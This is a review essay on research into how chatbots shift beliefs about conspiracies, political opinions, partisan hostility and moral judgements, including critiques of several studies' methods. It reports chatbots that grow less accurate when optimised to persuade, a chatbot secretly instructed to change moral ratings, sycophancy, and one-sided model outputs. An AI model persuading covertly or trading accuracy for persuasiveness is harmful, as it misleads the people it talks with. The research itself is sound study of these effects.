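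The participants in these experiments began unsure, so it is harder to say whether the chatbot softened or entrenched their views. Someone who moves from 50 to 30 has become surer that the theory is false, and someone who moves from 50 to 70 has become surer that it is true, though only one of them has moved closer to the truth. A chatbot that argues back makes people less sure only if they already lean against the position it argues for.

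### Moving political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of political persuasion by chatbots. Across three experiments, 76,977 people each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues, including climate change, public sector pay and mortgage rates.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's persuasiveness depended more on its training and instructions than on its size or on tailoring messages to each person, the two factors many people had worried about before the study. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. Both methods worked largely by getting the model to put more information into its replies.

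Packing in more information also made the replies less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims made by the models and found that methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. A likely reason is that a model can reliably produce only so many relevant facts. If it is instructed or trained to keep adding more, it will start to include claims that are garbled or made up. If so, people are responding to the number of claims, and the errors are a by-product. The result does not show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones.

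Readers given 20 specific claims in a few minutes can hardly check them all, so a large amount of evidence may persuade them even when its quality is poor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers worked on the study, says there is little evidence that anyone is using chatbots to persuade people maliciously at scale, though it expects this may change as the technology improves.

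Elections are a harder test because many voters have already chosen a side. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments run during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The experiments randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

In the United States, Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved almost four points in her favour, according to the website Brewminate. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points. In a smaller Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, opinions shifted by roughly 10 to 14 points. Opinions about a drug law that few people have thought about are presumably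 easier to change than opinions about Donald Trump.

These effects on candidate preference are larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements. When Lin's team contacted people again weeks later, about a third of the initial shift remained, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, almost all of the change lasted two months.

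Lin and colleagues found that the models persuaded people mainly with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. When the chatbots weren't allowed to use facts and evidence, their effect fell by more than half. In the conspiracy experiments, removing the counter-evidence had eliminated the effect, so something besides facts may also persuade people in politics, such as appeals to shared values or a polite case for a candidate they dislike. But some of the models' claims were inaccurate, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

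A change of opinion does not guarantee a change in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no correlation between chatbots' effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour.

### Why persuading someone is different from softening them

Most political studies mainly measure how far people moved towards the side the chatbot argued for. Positions can shift this way without anyone becoming less extreme or less certain.

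Suppose a chatbot argues for a higher minimum wage, and everyone who talks to it moves 10 points towards agreement on a 0-to-100 scale. Someone who starts at 30 moves to 40 and becomes less extreme, while someone who starts at 70 moves to 80 and becomes more extreme. The chatbot has persuaded both, but their average distance from the midpoint is still 20 points.

These numbers also don't measure how sure anyone is. Someone who moved from 45 to 55 might have been 80% sure that a higher minimum wage was wrong, and now be 80% sure that it is right. A campaigner would call that a success, but the person is no more open to doubt than before. Someone else might keep the same position but come to think, for the first time, that the other side has a reasonable case.

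A chatbot that argues well but fails to persuade people could even make them surer of their views, as happened in the experiments that Tormala and Rucker describe. None of the political persuasion studies discussed here reports a test of this.

The conspiracy experiments are easier to interpret because their scale ran from "definitely false" to "definitely true", so a drop from 80 to 63 is a loss of confidence. On a scale of support for a policy, the same drop would mean weaker support, and the person might be completely certain of that view.

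In another experiment, participants discussed a false or unsupported belief with GPT-4o for five rounds or five minutes. The researchers told them they were talking to an expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind*, participants became less certain whichever they were told, and 29% switched from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one.

Certainty fell for every belief in the experiment that was more common among Democrats and for most that were more common among Republicans. The exceptions were beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of Covid-19 vaccines. In a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a chatbot did weaken belief in conspiracy theories about the pandemic, so the subject alone can't explain this. Participants in that study had first explained their own reasons, which gave the chatbot something specific to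 answer.

These beliefs are all about facts. A chatbot can show someone that a photograph is genuine or a vote count was correct, but it can't settle in the same way whether abortion is wrong. Experiments on moral dilemmas are needed to show how far the results apply to moral views.

### Feelings about the other party

People can also come to dislike their opponents less without changing their views. *Affective polarisation* is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50.

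In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) predicted that people's feelings would change most when a conversation didn't go as they expected. Americans expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree. Researchers can't easily separate party from opinion with human volunteers, but a chatbot can play a Republican who favours gun control as easily as one who opposes it.

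Each of 1,983 Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue and described their position. They then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers compared the other groups with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion, because people most often discuss politics with someone who shares both.

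The gap in warmth averaged 47.5 points beforehand. It fell most, by 5.3 points (11%) relative to the comparison group, among people whose chatbot belonged to the opposing party and agreed with them. Most of this drop came from warmer feelings towards that party. These people also rated the other party's views on the issue as 11 points closer to their own than they otherwise would have.

When a chatbot aligned with the person's own party disagreed with them, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own side and towards opponents fell by 3.1 points, mainly because they felt cooler towards their own side. That counts as a fall in affective polarisation, but it does little to reduce hostility towards opponents.

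A chatbot from the other party that disagreed with people also reduced the gap, by 3.0 points, though less than one that agreed with them. But the 3.0-point reduction disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly noticed which side the chatbot took, so in this experiment arguing with an opponent had no dependable effect on hostility.

None of the conversations shifted people's own positions on the issue. A chatbot can therefore reduce hostility towards a party without persuading anyone to agree with the party's policies. People found the conversations that went against their expectations less satisfying, so they may not choose to have them.

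When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, the differences between the groups had disappeared, except that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own view. The experiment had no group that discussed a different topic, so part of the initial difference may have come from the comparison group becoming more partisan after talking to a like-minded chatbot.

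### Defending a view and playing devil's advocate

School debating teachers often make students argue for the side they oppose, to help them understand it. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also works with a chatbot. Most of their 527 American participants argued with a chatbot about subjects such as postal voting or trade unions. Some defended their own view, while others had to argue against it. A group of 58 wrote an essay for or against their own view without a chatbot.

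In Zhu and colleagues' study, people who defended their own view showed a larger fall in affective polarisation immediately afterwards than people who played devil's advocate (*d* = 0.21). Defending their own view also moved people further towards the other side of the issue (*d* = 0.20). Zhu and colleagues had expected playing devil's advocate to work better.

The result makes sense because the chatbot always opposed the side that the participant had to argue for. Participants who defended their own view therefore heard the case against it, while those who played devil's advocate heard a fluent defence of what they already believed. As in the experiments on flattery and conspiracy theories, the arguments that people heard seem to have mattered a good deal.

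Among people who played devil's advocate, affective polarisation fell further when the conversation was a collaborative discussion than when it was a debate (*d* = 0.26). The format made no significant difference for people who defended their own view, although the researchers had worried that a debate would entrench their views.

How much the chatbot added is less clear. Affective polarisation fell by about 0.3 SD among people who defended their own view to the chatbot, but writing an essay also reduced it, and the difference between the two narrowly missed statistical significance. With only 58 essay writers, the study could easily have missed a real difference. There is stronger evidence that the chatbot shifted people's positions more than the essay did (*d* = 0.43). Among people who played devil's advocate, the chatbot reduced affective polarisation no more than the essay did, and chatbot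 users understood the other side's perspective less well in the moment than essay writers.

Warmer feelings did not bring more democratic attitudes either. Support for democratic norms fell among those who defended their own view, relative to the essay writers (*d* = 0.35), and the chatbot made little difference to political intolerance. Playing devil's advocate was followed by a small rise in people's general tendency to take other perspectives over the next two weeks (*d* = 0.17). But that analysis was exploratory and had very few essay writers for comparison, so the result needs further testing.

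### Practising on an artificial opponent

Many Americans avoid political conversations with members of the other party. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) measured this reluctance by asking people to choose between talking to an opponent about immigration for three minutes and thinking about their own death for some length of time. The average participant found three minutes with a human opponent about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death. With a chatbot playing the opponent, the figure was 5.1 minutes.

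In four more experiments, the researchers tested the effects of such a conversation without asking the chatbot to win an argument. In one, 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes learning from the chatbot how a typical member of the other party thinks about environmental policy. Beforehand, Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. Afterwards, people's estimates of the other party's views were more accurate (*d* = 0.46), and they felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party on the 100-point thermometer.

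That experiment had no control group, but the next one did. Democrats who talked to a chatbot playing a Republican gave Republicans an average of 29 points. The average was 17 both for Democrats who discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot and for those who played the video game Space Invaders, so a pleasant chat with a machine was not enough to produce the effect. When the researchers analysed the conversations, they found that the chatbots playing opponents differed from the others more in the information they gave than in their friendliness.

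The conversation also made some people more willing to talk to a real opponent. After a five-minute chat about immigration with a chatbot playing the other side, 67% of participants chose to talk to a real member of the opposing party rather than contemplate death for three minutes, compared with 61% of the control group. The difference is modest, but participants had to do whatever they chose.

The extra warmth mostly faded within a week. In the last experiment, with 1,104 Democrats, the effect was substantial right after the conversation (*d* = 0.46) but close to zero and no longer statistically significant a week later (*d* = 0.05). When the researchers pooled this experiment with an earlier one, a small effect remained after a week (*d* = 0.12). A correction about a conspiracy theory may last longer because few people hear the theory defended every day, whereas they keep finding new reasons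 in the news to dislike the other party.

The chatbots also somewhat exaggerated the views of the partisans they represented. On a five-point scale of environmental concern, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and the Republican chatbot scored 3.1, while real Democrats averaged 4.1 and the Democratic chatbot scored 4.6. The chatbots still improved people's estimates, because many participants had started with an even more exaggerated view. But such a chatbot could make estimates less accurate for someone who already understood the other side well.

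Lira Luttges and colleagues cite experiments on conversations between people, which also suggest that argument is not the best way to reduce hostility. People from opposing parties became less polarised when they talked about their idea of a perfect day, but not when they debated their disagreements.

### Which outcomes each study changed

In the table, a dash means that the study's main findings do not cover that outcome.

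| Study | Position | Certainty | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | 27% of believers fell below the midpoint in the first experiment | Belief fell by about 20% and stayed down for two months | – |
| Boissin and colleagues | – | Fell, whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an expert | – |
| Experiment reported by Tech Policy Press | 29% switched to a more accurate belief | Fell for most beliefs | – |
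| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | Moved towards whichever side the chatbot argued for | Not separated from position | – |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Moved towards the chatbot's side | – | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Moved by about 2 to 14 points, with about a third of the shift left weeks later | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues | No change | – | Gap in warmth fell by up to 11%, but not a month later |
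| Zhu and colleagues | Moved towards the other side, most when people defended their own view | – | Gap in warmth fell, most when people defended their own view |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | – | – | Warmth towards opponents rose, but mostly faded within a week |

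## Do chatbots change moral judgements as well as political opinions?

Chatbots can change how people answer moral dilemmas, and in one careful experiment more than half of the effect remained two weeks later. But most of the dilemmas were hypothetical, and few participants probably had settled views on them. Researchers have rarely tested whether a chatbot's advice makes people more or less sure of a moral judgement. In two experiments that did test this, the advice made no measurable difference.

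### Why moral views might resist argument

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect chatbots to have little effect on moral judgements. People's moral principles are tied to their other values and beliefs, and people often suspect that anyone arguing against those principles has an agenda. Some psychologists also think that moral judgements come mainly from quick emotional reactions, which reasoning does little to change. People also tend to distrust machines on moral questions because machines don't feel anything. On the other hand, a chatbot seems to have no motives of its own, which might make people less defensive.

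In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether more emotional judgements are harder to change. They gave 130 people in Japan two well-known dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the first, you can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge to his death. Most people accept pulling the switch but recoil from pushing the man, so the researchers predicted that fewer people would change their minds about the footbridge.

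Participants judged the switch and footbridge cases, then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing arguments against their answers. About 32% changed sides on the switch and 37% on the footbridge, a difference that was not significant. Strong feelings about the footbridge therefore did not obviously make people harder to persuade. But no comparison group answered twice without seeing counterarguments, so some participants may have changed sides anyway. Others may have changed because they felt they were expected to, since the experimenter reminded them of their first answer and had them read the counterarguments aloud.

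### Arguing from rules or from consequences

Lyu and colleagues ran a longer experiment in which people could reply to the chatbot. They set up two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, such as the rule against harming an innocent person. The other argued from utilitarianism, which favours whatever does the most good overall.

The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, which the researchers assigned at random, and judged it again. After another two weeks they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot.

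In ordinary trolley problems, a person who refuses to push the man might care a lot about the rule against killing or care little about the five lives. *Process dissociation* separates these explanations by using two kinds of dilemma. In ten of the 20 dilemmas, a harmful act does a great deal of good, so rules forbid it but consequences favour it. For example, killing one person might save five lives. In the other ten, a similar act does little good, such as sparing five people a minor injury, so both rules and consequences count against it.

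The method assumes that consequences settle a person's answer with probability *U*. When they don't, the rule against harm leads the person to reject the act with probability *D*. The chances of rejecting the act are then:

little benefit: *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

large benefit: (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by 1 − *U* gives *D*. The table shows a person's answers before a conversation and two ways those answers might change.

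| | Rejects harm with little benefit | Rejects harm with large benefit | *U* (consequences) | *D* (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| After, if consequences gain weight | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| After, if the rule loses weight | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

In both cases the person accepts seven of the ten harmful acts that do a lot of good, up from four. In the first case, the person gives more weight to consequences than before but still cares about the rule as much. In the second, the only change is that the person is less bothered by harm. A study that used only dilemmas in which a harmful act does a lot of good would not distinguish these two changes.

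In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, each chatbot moved people towards the kind of reasoning it used. Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on the rule measure than those who had talked to the consequence-based one (*d* = 0.90), while the second group scored higher on the consequence measure (*d* = 0.98). Two weeks later, these gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73.

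These effects seem to have lasted better than the shifts in candidate preference that Lin and colleagues found. But the comparison is rough, since each person in the moral experiment had about 50 exchanges with the chatbot. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered the answers they gave after the conversation. The experiment doesn't show that they would have reasoned differently about a new dilemma.

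### Gaining one consideration or losing another

In this first experiment, people mostly seem to have given more weight to one moral consideration without giving less to the other. Those who talked to the rule-based chatbot gave more weight to rules and slightly less to consequences, though the decrease could easily be chance. Those who talked to the consequence-based chatbot gave more weight to consequences and about as much to rules as before.

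A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a control group who judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The consequence-based chatbot again led people to give more weight to consequences (*d* = 0.67), while the weight they gave to rules stayed about the same. People who talked to the rule-based chatbot gave more weight to rules than the control group did (*d* = 0.77) and less weight to consequences (*d* = −0.75).

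It isn't clear why the two experiments had such different results. The first compared people with their own earlier answers and the second compared them with other people, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps following a strict rule means ignoring the benefits of a harmful act, whereas someone who argues from consequences can still agree that harm is bad. The difference matters because someone who gains a second consideration may feel more torn, while someone who swaps one for the other may feel as sure as before. Lyu and colleagues did not ask participants how sure they felt.

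The researchers also asked participants about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including a right to abortion, a ban on most private gun ownership, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. They estimated an *indirect effect* by multiplying a chatbot's effect on a moral score by the difference in policy support associated with each extra point on that score. For example, the rule-based chatbot raised the rule score by 0.63 points, and each extra point was associated with about 0.8 points less support for a right to abortion on a seven-point scale, which gives an indirect effect of about −0.5.

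By this method, the rule-based chatbot made people less willing to vote for all 11 policies, and the consequence-based chatbot had no significant effect on any. The policies included both a gun ban and the death penalty, so the pattern doesn't favour the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think more about rules see approving a new policy as an act that might be wrong, so they prefer to leave things as they are. But only the first step in the calculation comes from random assignment, and the second is a correlation. People who give more weight to rules may oppose these policies for other reasons, such as religion. An indirect effect is also weaker evidence than a difference in support between people who talked to the chatbot and people who didn't.

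### A chatbot that pushed ratings towards the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that five-minute conversations changed people's core moral values and that the effect grew over two weeks. The paper's data don't support all of this.

The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly, and in another, a player passes the ball only to his close friends. Each participant discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them did so once more about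 two weeks later.

The chatbot was instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Among the 47 people, the high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 of them who had also given low ratings, those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Both changes moved people towards the middle of the scale, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can make moral judgements less extreme. It doesn't show whether a chatbot could entrench a moral judgement as easily, because the chatbot never pushed a stern judge to be sterner.

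Ratings can also drift towards the middle without any persuasion, through *regression to the mean*. Someone who rates an act 8 on an unusually stern day will probably give a lower rating next time, and someone who rates it 2 on an unusually lenient day will probably give a higher one. The stable average in the control condition doesn't rule this out, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise can cancel out.

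Teng and colleagues say they ruled out this explanation, and their case is fair for the ratings made straight after the conversation. They split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither group changed significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had targeted did, though the result for high ratings only just reached significance.

The two-week result is much weaker. By then the high control ratings had fallen too, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. They point out that the ratings the chatbot had lowered did not fall further in that time. But if the control ratings were falling towards them, the chatbot's effect was shrinking. The researchers don't report the right test, which would compare the whole change, from first rating to last, with the change in control ratings that began equally high.

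Their overall index of persuasion has a related flaw. When a person's rating fell from 8 to 7, the index counted the change as +0.125 if the chatbot had argued for leniency, but as −0.125 in the control condition. The same drift could therefore look like persuasion in one condition and the opposite in the other. At two weeks the difference on this index was barely significant (*p* = 0.043), after the researchers had left out two people with extreme scores.

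The effect sizes are also wrong, or at least mislabelled. The largest is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the main text. Either would be enormous as a Cohen's *d*, but the figures in the text seem to be the standard deviations of the changes. Dividing each average change by the matching figure gives effects of about 0.5 to 0.8, which fit the paper's significance tests much better. On this reading, there is no clear sign that the effect grew, and the ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those made just after the conversation.

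The control conversations were about cats and dogs, so it is hard to tell how much of the immediate change came from the chatbot's attempt to persuade. Five minutes of neutral discussion about the manager and his relative might also have made people's views more moderate. The chatbot had little reliable effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved, which is another reason to doubt that it changed their core values.

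### Advice as a way out of a dilemma

A chatbot may be able to change a moral judgement without good arguments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) showed people a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, along with advice for or against the sacrifice. They included an argument with only some of the advice, and told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a human moral adviser.

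*Justification optional*, the published version of the experiment, reports 1,269 participants. Their judgements moved with the advice they received, but adding a reason to the advice didn't make them more likely to accept it. This was true whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a person. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged the case without it.

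Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice gives people an easy way to escape a dilemma. Both options seem wrong, choosing between them is unpleasant, and a recommendation lets people stop thinking about it. Human advice can do this too, but chatbots make advice easier to get. In the published version, they write only that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found something similar with more ordinary problems, such as whether to keep a promise to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 when you could get $300 online. In their third experiment, 663 people in Britain gave an opinion on a problem, talked to a chatbot about other problems, and then saw its advice to take the selfish option. Advice that just restated the problem moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point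 scale, and advice with sensible reasons moved them no further.

But participants who saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, moved about 7 points away from the advice. Landes and colleagues think that people check advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, accept it as good enough. In an earlier experiment, people were equally swayed by a chatbot that had just given them useless advice on other matters, such as dealing with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. They seem to have judged each piece of advice separately.

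These results look quite different from those on conspiracy theories and politics, where chatbots lost much or all of their effect when they couldn't present facts. A likely explanation is that a short moral dilemma already contains most of the relevant facts. Everyone knows how many people are on the track, so a chatbot can add little except a recommendation. On a real moral question such as eating meat, there are many facts a person might not know, so reasons could matter more.

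Some evidence also counts against the idea that advice offers people an escape from hard decisions. If it did, decisions should feel easier with advice. In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a psychology dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (2026) asked people how easy they had found it to decide. Advice made no overall difference in either of two experiments, and in the hardest dilemmas of the first it made decisions feel slightly harder. These analyses were exploratory, and a person might feel relieved to have advice and still call the decision difficult. People may follow advice for the simpler reason that they were undecided and a small push was enough.

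### Whether advice makes people surer

Wolff also measured certainty directly. In the first experiment, 1,168 people made decisions about dilemmas with advice from an AI, advice from a human expert, or no advice, then rated how certain they were of each decision on a seven-point scale. Advice to follow a moral rule made people more likely to follow it. For a typical person and dilemma, the chance rose from about 42% without advice to about 56% with AI advice, and human advice had almost the same effect. Advice based on consequences had almost no effect, unlike the conversations in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

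People who received advice were neither more nor less certain than people who didn't, whether the dilemma was easy or hard. The second experiment used everyday choices between helping oneself and helping someone else. Advice again changed what people chose, in both directions, but not how certain they were.

This is the most direct evidence on chatbots and moral certainty, and it suggests that advice can change a person's decision without changing their confidence. But Wolff compared everyone who received advice with everyone who didn't. Some of the advice must have agreed with what people were already inclined to do, and some must have disagreed. If agreement made people more certain and disagreement made them less certain, as Rathje and colleagues found for politics, the two effects could have cancelled out. The advice was also a short written text. A conversation, in which people have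 to defend their view, might have a different effect.

The other experiments don't show whether chatbots change how certain people are of their moral views. Tamura and colleagues measured participants' confidence before showing them ChatGPT's counterargument, but not afterwards. About two-thirds of participants kept their position on each dilemma, and some of them may have become more certain because they thought they had withstood a good argument. Teng and colleagues collected confidence ratings only in a pilot study, to choose their scenarios. The experiments on feeling "in the right" after a personal quarrel didn't measure moral certainty.

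People may also fail to notice that advice has changed their minds. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that users underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice had influenced them. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80% of participants in that experiment said the statements they had read had not affected their answers. Someone who doesn't realise they have changed their mind has no reason to feel less sure of the new judgement than of the old one.

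Confidence also seems to affect who changes their mind. In the switch dilemma, people who had been less confident in their first answer were more likely to reverse it, whereas general trust in AI made no significant difference. Teng and colleagues used acts that people in the pilot study had not been very confident about, with average ratings between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. Most of the moral judgements that chatbots have changed in these experiments were therefore probably not firmly held. None of the researchers measured moral conviction, so the expectation that people's deepest moral views resist argument has hardly been tested with chatbots. A better test would have a chatbot argue against people who see abortion or eating meat as a clear matter of right and wrong, and ask them before and afterwards how sure they are.

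## What do chatbots say by default about contested moral and political questions?

Most of the chatbots in these experiments argued for a side the researchers had picked. When they aren't assigned a side, the leading chatbots usually give moderate answers about policy, often somewhat left of centre by American standards. Some commentators expect these answers to draw the public towards the centre, but their evidence is mostly about what chatbots write, not how readers respond. Audits of the same models have also found anything from heavy bias to almost none.

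### The case that chatbots moderate

In the essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the general public, and that language models are now shifting some of it back. Williams calls this "technocratising", a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to the essay. According to Hvylya's *Anti-social media*, Williams thinks chatbots have advantages over human experts because they can draw on a huge store of knowledge to answer a person's particular questions, don't get tired or frustrated, and don't make people feel looked down on.

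According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams also sees chatbots as an accidental version of an idea from the journalist Walter Lippmann. A century ago, Lippmann argued that the modern world was too vast for citizens to understand at first hand, and proposed expert bureaus to gather the facts and explain them.

The commercial part of the argument is that AI companies compete to sell expert-level answers, so a partisan or inaccurate chatbot is a worse product. Social media companies, by contrast, profit from attention, and divisive posts attract a lot of it. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper also quotes Williams as saying that dangerous or false answers can damage a company's reputation and lead to court cases. But companies also have a commercial reason to make chatbots agreeable, since people may stop using one that keeps telling them they are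 wrong.

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, calls chatbots a "converging" technology, meaning that they bring people's pictures of reality closer together. He mainly compares them with American television in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three similar network newscasts. Chatbots might have a similar effect because their developers train them on much the same text, and because a chatbot treats all users basically the same until they give it some context. After an immigration agent shot and killed a woman in her car in Minneapolis, for example, people on X asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said she had not, which annoyed many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

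Convergence can also spread a narrow or mistaken view. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired a reporter for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in Alabama.

Neither writer expects chatbots to transform politics on their own. Williams points out that most people pay little attention to politics, and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the information they receive. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is even more sceptical. It predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits and that lasting, large-scale changes in opinion will be hard to produce.

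### What the Financial Times analysis measured

John Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested the idea for the Financial Times in March 2026. He took questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had each chatbot discuss them with language models simulating users. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports that each chatbot discussed 61 topics several times, and that half of the simulated users had no political background while the other half had beliefs based on those of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch then matched simulated users with chatbots, using polling data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

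All the chatbots nudged these users away from the extremes. Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, which moved most people to the right but made conservative hardliners more moderate. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Burn-Murdoch reports that hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre, on average, when the chatbot knew their politics. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism.

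The size of the nudge came from a formula, however. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch averaged the user's starting position with the chatbot's answer:

new position = (0.8 × user's position) + (0.2 × chatbot's position)

On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), a chatbot might answer −2 to everyone. This formula moves each user 20% of the way toward the chatbot's answer, so a user at −8 moves to −6.8, a user at +8 moves to +6, and the gap between them shrinks from 16 points to 12.8. The gap would also shrink by 20% if the chatbot answered −10 to everyone, because the formula narrows it whenever everyone gets the same answer. Burn-Murdoch did find that the chatbots' answers were less extreme than hardliners' views, even when the chatbots had access to those views.

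The formula also predicts no change when a chatbot takes exactly the user's position, but Rathje and colleagues found that agreement backed by facts made people more extreme and more certain.

Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight has no good basis. Burn-Murdoch cited the large persuasion study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, but the chatbots in that study were trying to persuade people, so its results don't imply that users move a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot writes. Also, no one has shown that when a language model plays a user, its stated views change as a person's would. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, but this is less fair, because Burn-Murdoch says the result held after he accounted for it.

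From Arse to Elbow's blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) questions the survey data behind Burn-Murdoch's charts, which seemed to put a great many Americans on the far left. According to the blogger, a discussion with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky revealed that the data were designed to accentuate differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the far-left position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the apparent retreat from the extreme left was a move away from ordinary Democratic views. The blogger also points out that some fringe opinions turn out to be right, so a chatbot that steers people away from all of them will sometimes steer them away from the truth.

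From Arse to Elbow also disputes the claim that social media is inherently polarising. It argues that polarisation between Democrats and Republicans began to rise in the 1970s, long before social media, and that newspapers and television have amplified it more consistently. This weakens the contrast in Burn-Murdoch's title, but chatbots could still have a moderating effect whether or not social media polarises people.

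The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found is better evidence because it comes from people, but their participants made choices about matters such as sharing money, not party politics.

### Nearly 150,000 Swedish texts

Many people ask chatbots to write something, and few ask them to place themselves on a political scale, so Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six models ordinary writing tasks before Sweden's election in September 2026. They took most of their 107 issues from the online questionnaires that help Swedes choose a party. They combined each issue with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech, a press release or an Instagram caption, and worded each request in three ways (neutrally, in favour of the proposal, and against it). This gave 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 in all. Another language model then graded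 the texts from +2 (entirely for the proposal) to −2 (entirely against).

Given neutrally worded prompts, the model behind ChatGPT wrote balanced texts at least half the time on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of the proposal on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and the French model Mistral were similar overall, while Grok differed from them on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok's average score was +1.22, compared with −0.03 for the other five models.

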